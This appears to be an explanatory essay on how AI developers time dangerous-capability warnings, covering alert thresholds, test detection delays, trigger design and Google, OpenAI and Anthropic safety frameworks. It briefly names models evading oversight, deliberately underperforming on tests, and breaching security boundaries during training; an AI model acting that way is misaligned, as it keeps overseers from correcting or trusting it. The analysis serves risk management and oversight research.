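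The usual complaint about "we cannot rule it out" is that it gives very little information about how probable the danger is. If a developer rules out a danger only when its probability is below 1 per cent, the phrase applies at 2 per cent and at 90 per cent. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks current chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on biological risk, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of *New York Times* reporting. A developer could agree with him and still be unable to rule out that its model would help a novice.

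Each side is right about a different measure. Even after the 80-and-20 test came back clear, the danger was probable enough to justify monitoring users. Monitoring is such a small step that failing to rule out the danger is sufficient reason to take it, and demanding a precise probability would only waste time. But failing to rule out the danger is nowhere near enough to justify halting training.

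The standard can also be very hard to meet. By a standard approximation using the same significance test, a laboratory trial would need roughly 900 novices, about six times as many as took part, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the 2025 baseline. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by giving novices more time or measuring their progress through each step. But a developer that had to run a trial with that many novices before every release would probably stop trying to rule anything out.

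If every new model received the same finding, the tests would no longer affect any decision. Testers can prevent this by adding a probability estimate and saying what would change it. They might write, "We can't rule out that this model doubles a novice's odds of success. We put the chance at 2 to 8 per cent, and a trial with 900 novices that found no significant gain would bring it below 1 per cent." The leadership could start monitoring users immediately, then decide whether the trial was worth the wait.

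## How early must a warning come?

An AI developer can calculate how early a warning must come, because it knows how often it tests its models and can estimate how long its engineers need to build safeguards.

### The lead-time condition

Suppose a developer tests its best model every three months, needs one month to analyse the results and then eight months to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, its models cross the alert threshold the day after a test:

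| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A test finds the best model just below the alert threshold. The next day, an improved version crosses it. |
| 3 | The next test shows that a model has crossed. |
| 4 | The developer finishes its analysis and starts on the safeguards. |
| 12 | The safeguards are ready. |

The developer is safe only if no model reaches the capability threshold before month 12. The safety buffer must therefore cover the interval between tests, the time to analyse the results and the time to prepare safeguards. Here these take 3, 1 and 8 months, so the buffer must be 12 months.

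The buffer is a gap in capability, so the developer has to convert these months into a test result. If measured capability doubles every d months and the buffer must last b months, capability will double b/d times before the danger arrives. The alert threshold must then sit at this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−b/d)

If capability doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so an alert threshold that gives a year's warning must be at one eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, the threshold can be at about 30 per cent. For example, if the danger begins when a model can complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the developer would need an alert at five-hour tasks under the faster trend and at 12-hour tasks under the slower one.

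When progress is faster, the developer therefore has to raise the alarm earlier, when it knows less. A model that manages five-hour tasks is still far from managing 40-hour ones. If progress slowed to a doubling every seven months after the alert, models would reach the dangerous level in 21 months instead of 12. The testers may also have set the dangerous level too high or too low, or progress may stall.

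The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A developer that expected a doubling every seven months and wanted a 12-month buffer would set its alert threshold at 30 per cent. If progress then sped up to a doubling every four months, the buffer would shrink to just under seven months. Testing and analysis could take four of those months, which would leave less than three for work that takes eight.

A developer can avoid very early alerts by needing less time to respond:

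| Preparation | Buffer needed | Alert threshold if capability doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 months | 13% | 30% |
| Test every month | 10 months | 18% | 37% |
| Build most of the safeguards beforehand, leaving 2 months' work | 6 months | 35% | 55% |

Preparing safeguards beforehand helps most in this example because they take the longest to build. It means spending money before any alert, but the same monitoring system or secure storage will usually protect the next model too.

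A developer that fails the condition may still be safe if it can delay release. Suppose a test today puts its best model at 25 per cent of the dangerous level and capability doubles every four months. A dangerous model is then eight months away, but analysis and safeguards take nine. If the threat comes from users of the public product, the developer can release that model a month late. If the threat comes from thieves who could steal the model as soon as it exists, the developer must either pause training or accept a month without adequate protection.

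### How Google sets its alert thresholds

In its first safety framework, in May 2024, Google measured the buffer partly in *effective compute*, a single number that combines a model's size, training data, training computation and improvements in method. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It would choose tests that it was confident a model would pass while still at least one such interval away from a capability threshold.

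This buffer covered the interval between tests but not the time needed to analyse results or prepare safeguards. To allow for that time, Google planned to pause development or deployment, or add other protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the alert threshold before the safeguards were ready.

An interval measured in compute usefully adjusts to the pace of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months, but if it grows a hundredfold, the same increase takes less than five months. The developer automatically tests more often when progress speeds up, though its engineers don't build safeguards any faster.

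Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists three later versions of the framework. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Version 3.1 has no fixed testing interval. Google now fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have improved enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. It runs lighter checks on various versions after further training. If progress is so fast that the buffer no longer seems adequate, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

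These are the right two adjustments, since the first shortens the interval and the second lengthens the buffer. But Google doesn't state how many months the buffer should last or what rate of progress would make it inadequate. In 2024 an outsider with access to the company's records could have checked whether it had tested after each sixfold increase, but under the current version they would have to trust Google's judgement. The newsletter frontierrisk welcomes the update overall in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but makes a similar complaint about limited external accountability.

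Version 3.1 also lets Google wait until a model reaches a capability threshold to choose specific safeguards, so that they suit the threats at the time, although Google applies some safeguards earlier. Waiting avoids building the wrong protection, but any measure that takes months to build will then arrive too late unless Google holds the model back.

#### Tracked Capability Levels

Google has two Tracked Capability Levels, which mark models that could already cause "significant but not severe" harm:

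- A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack with significant consequences.
- A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness if it understands its own deployment well enough, and can get around basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control.

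The weapons level gives early notice of severe harm only if models learn to help with smaller attacks first. This is plausible, but smaller and larger attacks may require such similar skills that a model learns to help with both at once. Google also doesn't define the boundary between significant and severe harm, so two assessors could classify the same model differently.

The stealth level is more useful for gaining time. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the risk that the model will act against its developers' wishes, including when Google's own employees use it. The framework's other thresholds for that danger all concern AI research, and a model might learn to evade oversight long before it could do a researcher's job.

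Those research thresholds also have a timing problem. In 2024, Google set one at a model that "could significantly accelerate" AI research, for example by tripling the pace of improvement in algorithms. In version 3.1, the threshold is a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress already substantially faster than in the past. Google can verify this more easily because it can measure its own rate of progress, but the danger has begun by the time a model reaches the threshold. All the lead time therefore has to come from the lower alert threshold.

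A late warning that AI is speeding up AI research would also leave less time to prepare for other dangers. If capability doubles every four months instead of seven, every buffer based on the slower rate becomes too short. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole so far, although AI is automating parts of it.

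Several alerts may also come at once. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage saying that Google could not rule out that the same model, without safeguards, was approaching the capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth. A developer that has allowed eight months for one set of safeguards may need longer if the same engineers have to build three.

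### Why tests detect danger late

The 12-month calculation assumes that the first test after a model crosses the alert threshold will detect the crossing. Real tests can miss it, and *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how late detection may come.

The analysis assumes that testers can rank all dangers on a single scale of severity, and that a test for a danger more severe than the AI system can cause always fails. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds, so it is a *lower bound* on the danger, which means it can be too low but never too high.

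How far the estimate falls below the truth depends on the *detection rate*, which measures how sensitive the tests are at each level of severity. If the rate is a constant k, the chance of having noticed that the system is past a threshold, once it is x levels beyond it, is:

1 − e^(−kx)

With k = 0.5, testers have a 39 per cent chance of having noticed by the time the system is one level past the threshold, and a 63 per cent chance by two levels. With k = 2, the chances are 86 and 98 per cent.

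Bova and colleagues simulated both rates on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and the danger rising by one level per period. They then repeated the simulation with almost no testing above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to design harder tests.

| Tests | Average delay when testers notice | Chance that they never notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | 0.5 periods | Almost zero |
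| Weak at every level | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Sensitive up to level 6, then almost none | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, then almost none | 1.27 periods | 40% |

The recorded delay is shorter in the last row than in the second only because testers miss many of the crossings they would otherwise have noticed late. A developer that counted only the delays in its records would think its testing had improved.

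In the model, a developer that tests only at the threshold it fears most won't see the danger rising towards that threshold, and may conclude that it can cut the testing budget. If it instead tests only for capabilities slightly beyond those of current systems, its estimates fall further and further behind. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between the two kinds of test.

The lead-time condition can include these delays. Suppose each level on the scale corresponds to one doubling of capability, and capability doubles every four months. The average delay is then two months with sensitive tests and six with weak ones, so the 12-month buffer has to grow to 14 or 18 months. The alert threshold falls from 13 per cent of the dangerous level to about 9 or 4 per cent. These figures allow only for the average delay, and with sensitive tests more than a third of crossings would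 take longer than that to notice.

These figures show how the delays interact, but they don't predict how late a real developer would be. Bova and colleagues tried to relate their model to published tests by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and found it hard to infer detection rates from the results. They also left out false positives, so the model can't be used to weigh earlier detection against extra false alarms.

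The reasons given for late detection don't depend on exact numbers. Competition shortens the time for testing, and a developer that can guess when its rivals will release their models may treat that date as a deadline. Funding for new tests may run out just as systems outgrow the old ones. AI systems may deliberately do badly on tests. And people with a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then spend their remaining effort justifying that decision. Better tests would not help in that case, because the developer already has the warning it needs.

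### Other ways to gain time

Shevlane and colleagues proposed making forecasts from small experimental models. A developer can make these forecasts before a large training run begins. If the run takes four months, a good forecast could add about four months of lead time, and the developer could still change its plans cheaply. Forecasts work best for measures that improve smoothly as models grow, such as perplexity, and worst for skills that small models lack.

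During the run, *leading indicators* such as perplexity can prompt closer testing sooner. In the 12-month example, a developer that noticed an unusual improvement within days and tested immediately could save almost all of the three-month interval, reducing the buffer it needs to about nine months. Its alert threshold could then rise from 13 to 21 per cent. It would still need regular tests for skills that perplexity does not reflect.

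Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research suggest looking for *precursory capabilities*, the components of a dangerous capability that a model is likely to acquire first. For help with making a virus, these might include choosing the right DNA fragments, interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment and explaining what went wrong. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), they group precursors into zones by how close each is to the final capability. They want developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as internal tests find it.

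Precursors indicate which danger is approaching better than they indicate when it will arrive. A model may have all the components of a dangerous capability long before it can combine them, or before a novice can use them, as the 2025 laboratory trial suggested.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, use a simpler scheme in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A *red line* marks a level of danger they consider intolerable, and a *yellow line* below it serves as an early warning. The laboratory applied the scheme to leading models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven kinds of risk. No model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

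Those models are now old, but the results show that a single yellow line is useful mainly the first time a model crosses it. Once most models have crossed it, another crossing gives little information about how much time is left. A developer could add more lines between yellow and red, or report how fast successive models are moving from yellow toward red.

### When a buffer isn't enough

Sudden jumps in capability are the hardest case for any alert threshold. If the threshold is set at one eighth of the dangerous level, a new model more than eight times as capable as its predecessor could pass both the threshold and the dangerous level between two tests. Bova and colleagues point out that danger may follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply. Someone who extrapolates from the slow part will predict the steep part much too late.

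Bova and colleagues suggest that governments could gain time for testing by requiring developers to scale up gradually. If each new model were at most twice as capable as the last, a developer whose best model was just below one eighth of the dangerous level could not reach that level before its fourth new model. But a developer controls how much computation it uses in training, not how capable the model becomes. Scaling up gradually makes a large jump in capability less likely and gives testers a chance to notice unusual progress, but it can't guarantee that every increase will be small.

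#### Better tools after release

A model can also become more dangerous after training. Someone may fine-tune it or build better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. In 2024, Google already counted any reasonably foreseeable gains of this kind as part of a model's capability. Google now tries to test models with the tools people are likely to use.

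Google also acknowledges that others may put far more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than Google does in its tests, so the tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does. This seems reasonable while the model stays inside the company, but much less so if a state with its own research programme steals the model.

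A developer can lower its alert threshold to allow for later gains from better tools. If those tools might double what a released model can do, a threshold of one eighth should become one sixteenth. If the four-month doubling time already includes improvements in tools, part of this adjustment counts the same gain twice. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can also repeat the tests whenever the tools improve, then add safeguards or withdraw the model if necessary.

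#### Danger before release

A test shortly before release is too late to prevent the theft of a partly trained model, or harm that a model causes during training or testing, as in the Hugging Face breach. The developer needs an alert from an earlier, weaker model and must finish the safeguards before giving the new model tools.

Google covers part of this period. It requires safeguards against dangers from AI research and from models that evade control before "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. It requires safeguards against misuse for weapons or cyberattacks only before external release, because it considers existing controls such as background checks sufficient for its own employees.

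Security against theft is difficult to time because strong protection may take years to build. Google recommends exceptional security for a model that could fully automate the work of one of its AI research teams. Suppose this security took two years to build. With three months between tests and one month of analysis, the buffer would have to last 28 months, or seven doublings at four months each. The alert threshold would then be below 1 per cent of the dangerous level, and a test result that low would be almost no evidence about the danger. A developer that expects to build such a model should start building the security without waiting for an alert.

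#### Open weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a developer publishes them, others can copy the model, remove its safeguards and keep improving it with new tools. The developer can't recall the model, so if a later test shows that it has become dangerous, it will be too late for the developer to remove the danger.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to estimate how capable the model could become over the next several years. If better tools doubled what the model could do every year, a model at one eighth of the dangerous level would reach that level in three years without any further work by its developer. The developer can get some evidence by first offering the model on its own servers for several months and seeing how much users and toolmakers add to its capabilities, while it can still withdraw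 the model.

Google allows the release of weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It also considers the added risk low if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That argument is strong when the weights of an equally capable model are already public, because keeping another model's weights private would prevent very little harm. It is much weaker when the rival model runs only on its owner's servers, because the owner can still add filters or shut it down.

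After a developer releases a model's weights, most of the useful measures depend on others. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and software makers can fix the flaws a model might find. They also need time to prepare, so the developer should warn them before it releases the weights.

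## What should a warning tell its recipient to do?

A warning can arrive a year before the danger and still achieve nothing if nobody has agreed how to respond to it. Often it leads only to more study. An executive who reads that a model "may be approaching a dangerous level of cyber capability" could delay the release, which would annoy customers, or do nothing, which would look reckless if the warning proved right. Ordering another test takes little effort and avoids both problems, but it postpones the decision about the release.

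More testing is often sensible, but it needs an end date and someone who must act on the result. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can respond to a report on a model's capabilities by finding that the model has crossed a threshold, finding that it hasn't, or recommending further research. The group can also ask for further evaluation when it reviews the safeguards. The sections that list these options set no deadline for the extra work.

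### The parts of a trigger

A *trigger* is a rule, agreed before a test, for what to do if the test gives a certain result. A usable trigger has six parts: an indicator, a level, a person responsible, an action, a deadline and a condition for standing down.

The table shows a trigger for a cyber capability, using the invented example from earlier. There, the danger begins when a model can complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and an alert at five-hour tasks gives the developer a 12-month buffer.

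| Part | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many of 30 simulated break-ins the model completes. Each takes a skilled person about five hours. The tasks are private, the model doesn't refuse, and it has the best available tools. |
| Level | 15 or more |
| Person responsible | The head of security, or a named deputy. The testers must tell them within 24 hours. |
| Action | Move all tests of the model to isolated networks, monitor users for signs of attacks, and start building safeguards for a much stronger model. |
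| Deadline | Two days for isolation and monitoring, one month for a full analysis, and nine months for the safeguards. If the safeguards are late, the developer releases no stronger model until they are ready. |
| Standing down | The model completes nine or fewer tasks in each of two new sets of 30, and an outside tester confirms that the developer tried at least as hard to bring out its abilities. |

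The level has to be a number because people can argue indefinitely about what a description means. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. This describes the danger well, but two testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and which ones are "hardened". OpenAI therefore also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold.

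Without a condition for standing down, a developer could cancel an alert by repeating the test until it got a low score. Suppose the model in the example can really complete half of all such tasks. It would score below 15 by chance in about 43 per cent of repeat tests, so a developer that ran three more tests would have an 81 per cent chance of at least one such score. Under the condition in the table, the same model would have only about a one in 2,200 chance of clearing the alert. A model that is less capable than it seemed would usually clear it. If the first score was high only because the tasks had leaked, and the model can really complete a fifth of them, it would score low enough on both new tests about 88 per cent of the time.

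OpenAI has a trigger with most of these parts for models that misbehave during training and testing. In August 2026, it described detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text and send anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

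Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause instead of more study. The cost-loss rule shows when that makes sense. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs $500,000 and a necessary one prevents $50 million of damage. The action threshold is then 1 per cent, so the teams should let the model continue only if they are at least 99 per cent sure that the alarm is false. If a pause cost $20 million, the threshold would be 40 per cent, and demanding conclusive proof that the alarm is false would be too strict.

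OpenAI's description assigns the decision to three teams, so each might wait for another to act. It also doesn't identify who may restart the activity if the alarm turns out to be real.

### What if-then commitments add

An if-then commitment is a promise, usually a public one, to take specific actions if a trigger is met. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could guide someone through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer the model to users only if even a determined person reliably couldn't get that help from it. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model, or even keep it.

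The promise is useful long before any model reaches the trigger. Testers know which question they have to answer and can design tests for it. Managers can plan backwards from the date they expect a model to reach the trigger. If that is two years away and the safeguards will take 18 months, they have six months to find the engineers. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of preparing its next level of safeguards in time.

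Karnofsky also hoped that companies would try out rules that regulators could later adopt. He hoped they would compete to build better safeguards too, since a developer without them would have to hold its models back. That incentive depends on developers actually being willing to stop. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of safety frameworks, but developers word these conditions very differently.

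### What three developers promise

#### Google

Under Google's version 3.1, the response plan that follows an alert may include changing the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the capability threshold is still distant. This would usually mean raising the alert threshold.

Raising the threshold can be the right response if a test turns out to be much easier than the task Google fears, because the old threshold would produce false alarms for every later model. But raising it could remove an inconvenient warning. An outsider would struggle to tell which of these had happened, because Google involves outside experts only "as needed" and the framework gives no measurable definition of "distant" or "acceptable".

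Google's rules become firmer once a model reaches a capability threshold. The company must then write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. But Google itself still decides how much risk to accept.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a model with High capability, and safeguards before it deploys one. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development too. In all three fields it tracks, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

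This is a clear instruction to stop, but OpenAI sets the standard for ending the halt. The first version of the framework was stricter as written. According to Karnofsky, it allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after accounting for safeguards, so specifying safeguards was not enough unless they also brought the score down to that level.

One rule in OpenAI's 2025 version suits early warnings well. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards before formally deciding whether the model has crossed it.

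In that version, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, but designated Astra Critical under the existing framework on 1 September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It published a further account of its safety reviews in November, but doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of that month.

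OpenAI's rules for its most dangerous models are therefore spread across the 2025 framework and several later announcements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities or specified how confident it had to be in its safeguards. It concluded that the document wasn't much of a commitment. OpenAI also has a separate framework for legal compliance, which may define catastrophic risk differently from the 2025 framework.

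#### Anthropic

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't prepare adequate safeguards in time, but version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, no longer makes that pause automatic. The company may go ahead even when its case for doing so rests heavily on the risks from other developers' models, provided its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust explicitly approve. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace.

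Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates. In February 2026, for example, it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October. Outsiders can check a dated goal more easily than a promise of "adequate" safeguards. But this goal was tied to the calendar, and faster progress in AI capabilities could have made the safeguards necessary sooner.

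Anthropic is still changing its rules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company suggested in its October roadmap that policies on releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of development. Anthropic can also still pause when no rule requires it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported in November 2026 that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay proactive and said no safety or security risk had prompted it, so nobody outside the company could have predicted it from a test result.

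### How graders judged the promises

Vague rules are common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers made the first assessments, and two more checked them for consistency. A framework scored lower for writing "we may consider" than for "we will".

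The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent, and the lowest score was 8. A developer that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so developers could have improved considerably without inventing any provisions.

Two of the graders' concepts closely match the parts of a trigger. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, and a *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair them. For example, if a model completes 15 of 30 break-ins, its safeguards must stop at least 99 per cent of attempts to misuse it. Without a threshold for the safeguards, a developer could satisfy its commitment by adding a weak filter.

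The graders assessed both kinds of indicator in an area called risk analysis and evaluation, which also covered how much risk developers would accept. The median score in this area was 17 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 28 per cent. A framework that combined the best provisions would have scored only 39 per cent, the lowest of the four areas assessed. Every developer scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

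The graders criticised the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" in Google DeepMind's framework. It doesn't identify who decides, what evidence they need or when they must act, so almost any decision would comply with it. Most developers used similar language even for pausing development, and it was often unclear who could make or veto the final decision.

The scores should be read with some caution. Several graders had co-written the proposal they adapted their criteria from, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework that came third, by the Emirati company G42. The graders assessed whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good, so a developer could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high. They also graded only what companies promised in writing, and what companies do may be better or worse. Anthropic and Google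 have since revised their frameworks, but OpenAI's score still seems to apply to its current one.

### Should developers bind themselves in advance?

The main argument for binding commitments is that a company is under less pressure, and can set a threshold more fairly, before it knows which product the threshold will delay. Once a model is nearly ready, the company's leaders know what the company would lose by delaying it, while the danger is still uncertain. They may then find reasons to doubt a test they would have accepted a year earlier.

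xAI, the developer of the Grok models, shows how a threshold can disappear at the wrong moment. Stelling and colleagues note that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained specific thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a developer that had bound itself to them would have had to explain the change.

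A public commitment also lets employees and journalists compare a company's actions with what it promised. Competitors may be more willing to hold back if they know in advance when others will do the same.

The case for discretion is that a commitment can only be as good as the tests behind it. If a developer had promised to restrict any model that matched virologists on a written test, then after the 2025 laboratory trial it would have had to either keep an expensive restriction that looked unnecessary or break its promise and lose some credibility.

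Rules can also be too narrow, as OpenAI's were before the Hugging Face breach, but judgement failed in that case too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the new monitoring had not covered the model responsible because the company had underestimated what it could do. People deciding case by case can misjudge a model as easily as people writing rules.

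Strict commitments may also lead developers to promise less. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company's lawyers have a reason to write "may" instead of "will". And a company can rewrite a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong, and a voluntary commitment falls somewhere between willingness and requirement.

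Developers can combine the approaches in several ways, and each has a weakness:

- They can fix the procedure and leave the decision open. For example, a named person outside the product team must decide within two weeks of an alert. This prevents endless study but doesn't prevent a bad decision.
- They can set a default action that the leadership may override only by publishing its reasons. This works well if the leadership cares about its reputation, but publishing the reasons might reveal the dangerous capability to attackers.
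- They can forbid any change to a threshold while an alert is active, so that a correction applies only to later models. This prevents the leadership from moving the threshold to clear a particular model, but a faulty test might delay a harmless one.

#### When a rival does not take the same precautions

Several frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards in response to what its rivals do. OpenAI may do so only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and if it judges that relaxing its own won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

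As part of its ordinary assessment, Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It may also treat its protection against theft as adequate if that protection is at least as strong as what other developers use for similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't make a public announcement a condition of relying on these comparisons.

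The cost-loss rule partly supports such clauses. If anyone can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, a second developer's restrictions inconvenience its users but prevent almost none of the harm.

But the clauses could also lower standards across the industry. Stelling and colleagues warn that if developers measure their risk against their competitors', they may all gradually weaken their safeguards. Suppose three developers stop 99, 95 and 80 per cent of misuse attempts. The second could drop to 81 per cent and still be more protective than the third, and the first could then drop to 82 and still be more protective than the second. Two of the three would then stop far fewer attempts than before. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but the company itself judges whether the condition is met.

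Shared rules would remove much of the reason for these clauses. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants common capability thresholds partly so that developers who put safety first don't lose out to those who don't. Until such rules exist, a clause that responds to a model a rival has already released is easier to defend than one that responds to a model a rival might release.

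### Matching the measure to the evidence

Much of the disagreement about binding commitments concerns expensive measures. Few people would mind if a weak warning automatically led to closer monitoring, even if the warning later proved false. A developer can therefore attach a separate trigger to each measure. For the cyber example, the triggers might look like this:

| Evidence | Measure | How the developer undoes it |
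|---|---|---|
| The model completes half of the five-hour tasks. | Isolate its tests, monitor users and start building safeguards. | Return to ordinary monitoring once two new tests clear the model. |
| A stronger model completes half of the 20-hour tasks, and testers can't rule out the danger. | Limit detailed cyber help to vetted users and briefly delay the wider release. | Open access in stages as the safeguards pass their tests. |
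| Outside testers confirm that a model can break into well-protected networks without help. | Stop its training and use until adequate safeguards are in place. | Resume once the outside testers have checked the safeguards. |

The head of security can take the action in the first row the same day, without a leadership meeting. Halting training, in the last row, could cost billions of dollars, so the developer should first check that the test was sound, but it can pause training for a few days while it checks.

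A measure that can be undone is worth taking on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a delay of several months cost $2.5 billion and averted $50 billion of harm if the model was dangerous, so its action threshold was 5 per cent. Suppose the first month of delay costs $0.4 billion, and during that month the developer runs a test that flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. The developer releases the model if the test doesn't flag it, and otherwise continues the delay for the remaining $2.1 billion.

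If p is the probability of danger, the test flags the model with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). The developer averts the $50 billion of harm only when a dangerous model is flagged, so the plan is worthwhile if:

0.4 + 2.1 × (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)) < 50 × 0.8p

This holds whenever p is above about 2.1 per cent, so a 3 per cent chance of danger would justify the one-month delay but not a commitment to the full delay.

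Some precautions are easy enough to take without a warning. According to Scripps News, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Because the wait applies every time, nobody has to argue that a particular model looks dangerous before testers get two weeks to check it.

A short delay is useful only if the developer is willing to act on what it learns. In the example, if the leadership would release the model after a month regardless of the test result, the delay would cost $0.4 billion and prevent almost none of the harm.

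## How have developers acted on real warnings?

In 2025, developers who received warnings about their own models added safeguards and went ahead with the release. In 2026, they also withheld some models from the public, and OpenAI stopped training runs, mostly after something had gone wrong.

### Precautions in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These were mainly filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. According to the system card, a safety document published with the model, Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could give dangerous help to people with basic technical training, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models.

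One of the indicators was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. They wrote plans but did no laboratory work, so the trial did not establish whether a novice would succeed, and Anthropic's experts had to judge how much the result mattered.

Anthropic specified an actor and a harm in its warning, and had safeguards in place when it released the model. It gave no probability, but filters on a narrow range of requests are worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. The laboratory trial with 153 novices later found no clear gain from using models of the same period. A sceptic could therefore call ASL-3 a false alarm, but that wouldn't mean Anthropic was wrong to apply it.

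Google reported in June 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. Google thought revised versions might reach the capability threshold within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards but did not change the release. Of the cases here, this is the closest to how a safety buffer is supposed to work.

The 2025 alert may have come very early. In autumn 2026, Google was still saying only that it could not rule out that a much newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching its cyber threshold. If the threshold stayed the same, the alert came at least 15 months before the danger. But Google revised its framework between the two statements, so they may not refer to the same level of capability.

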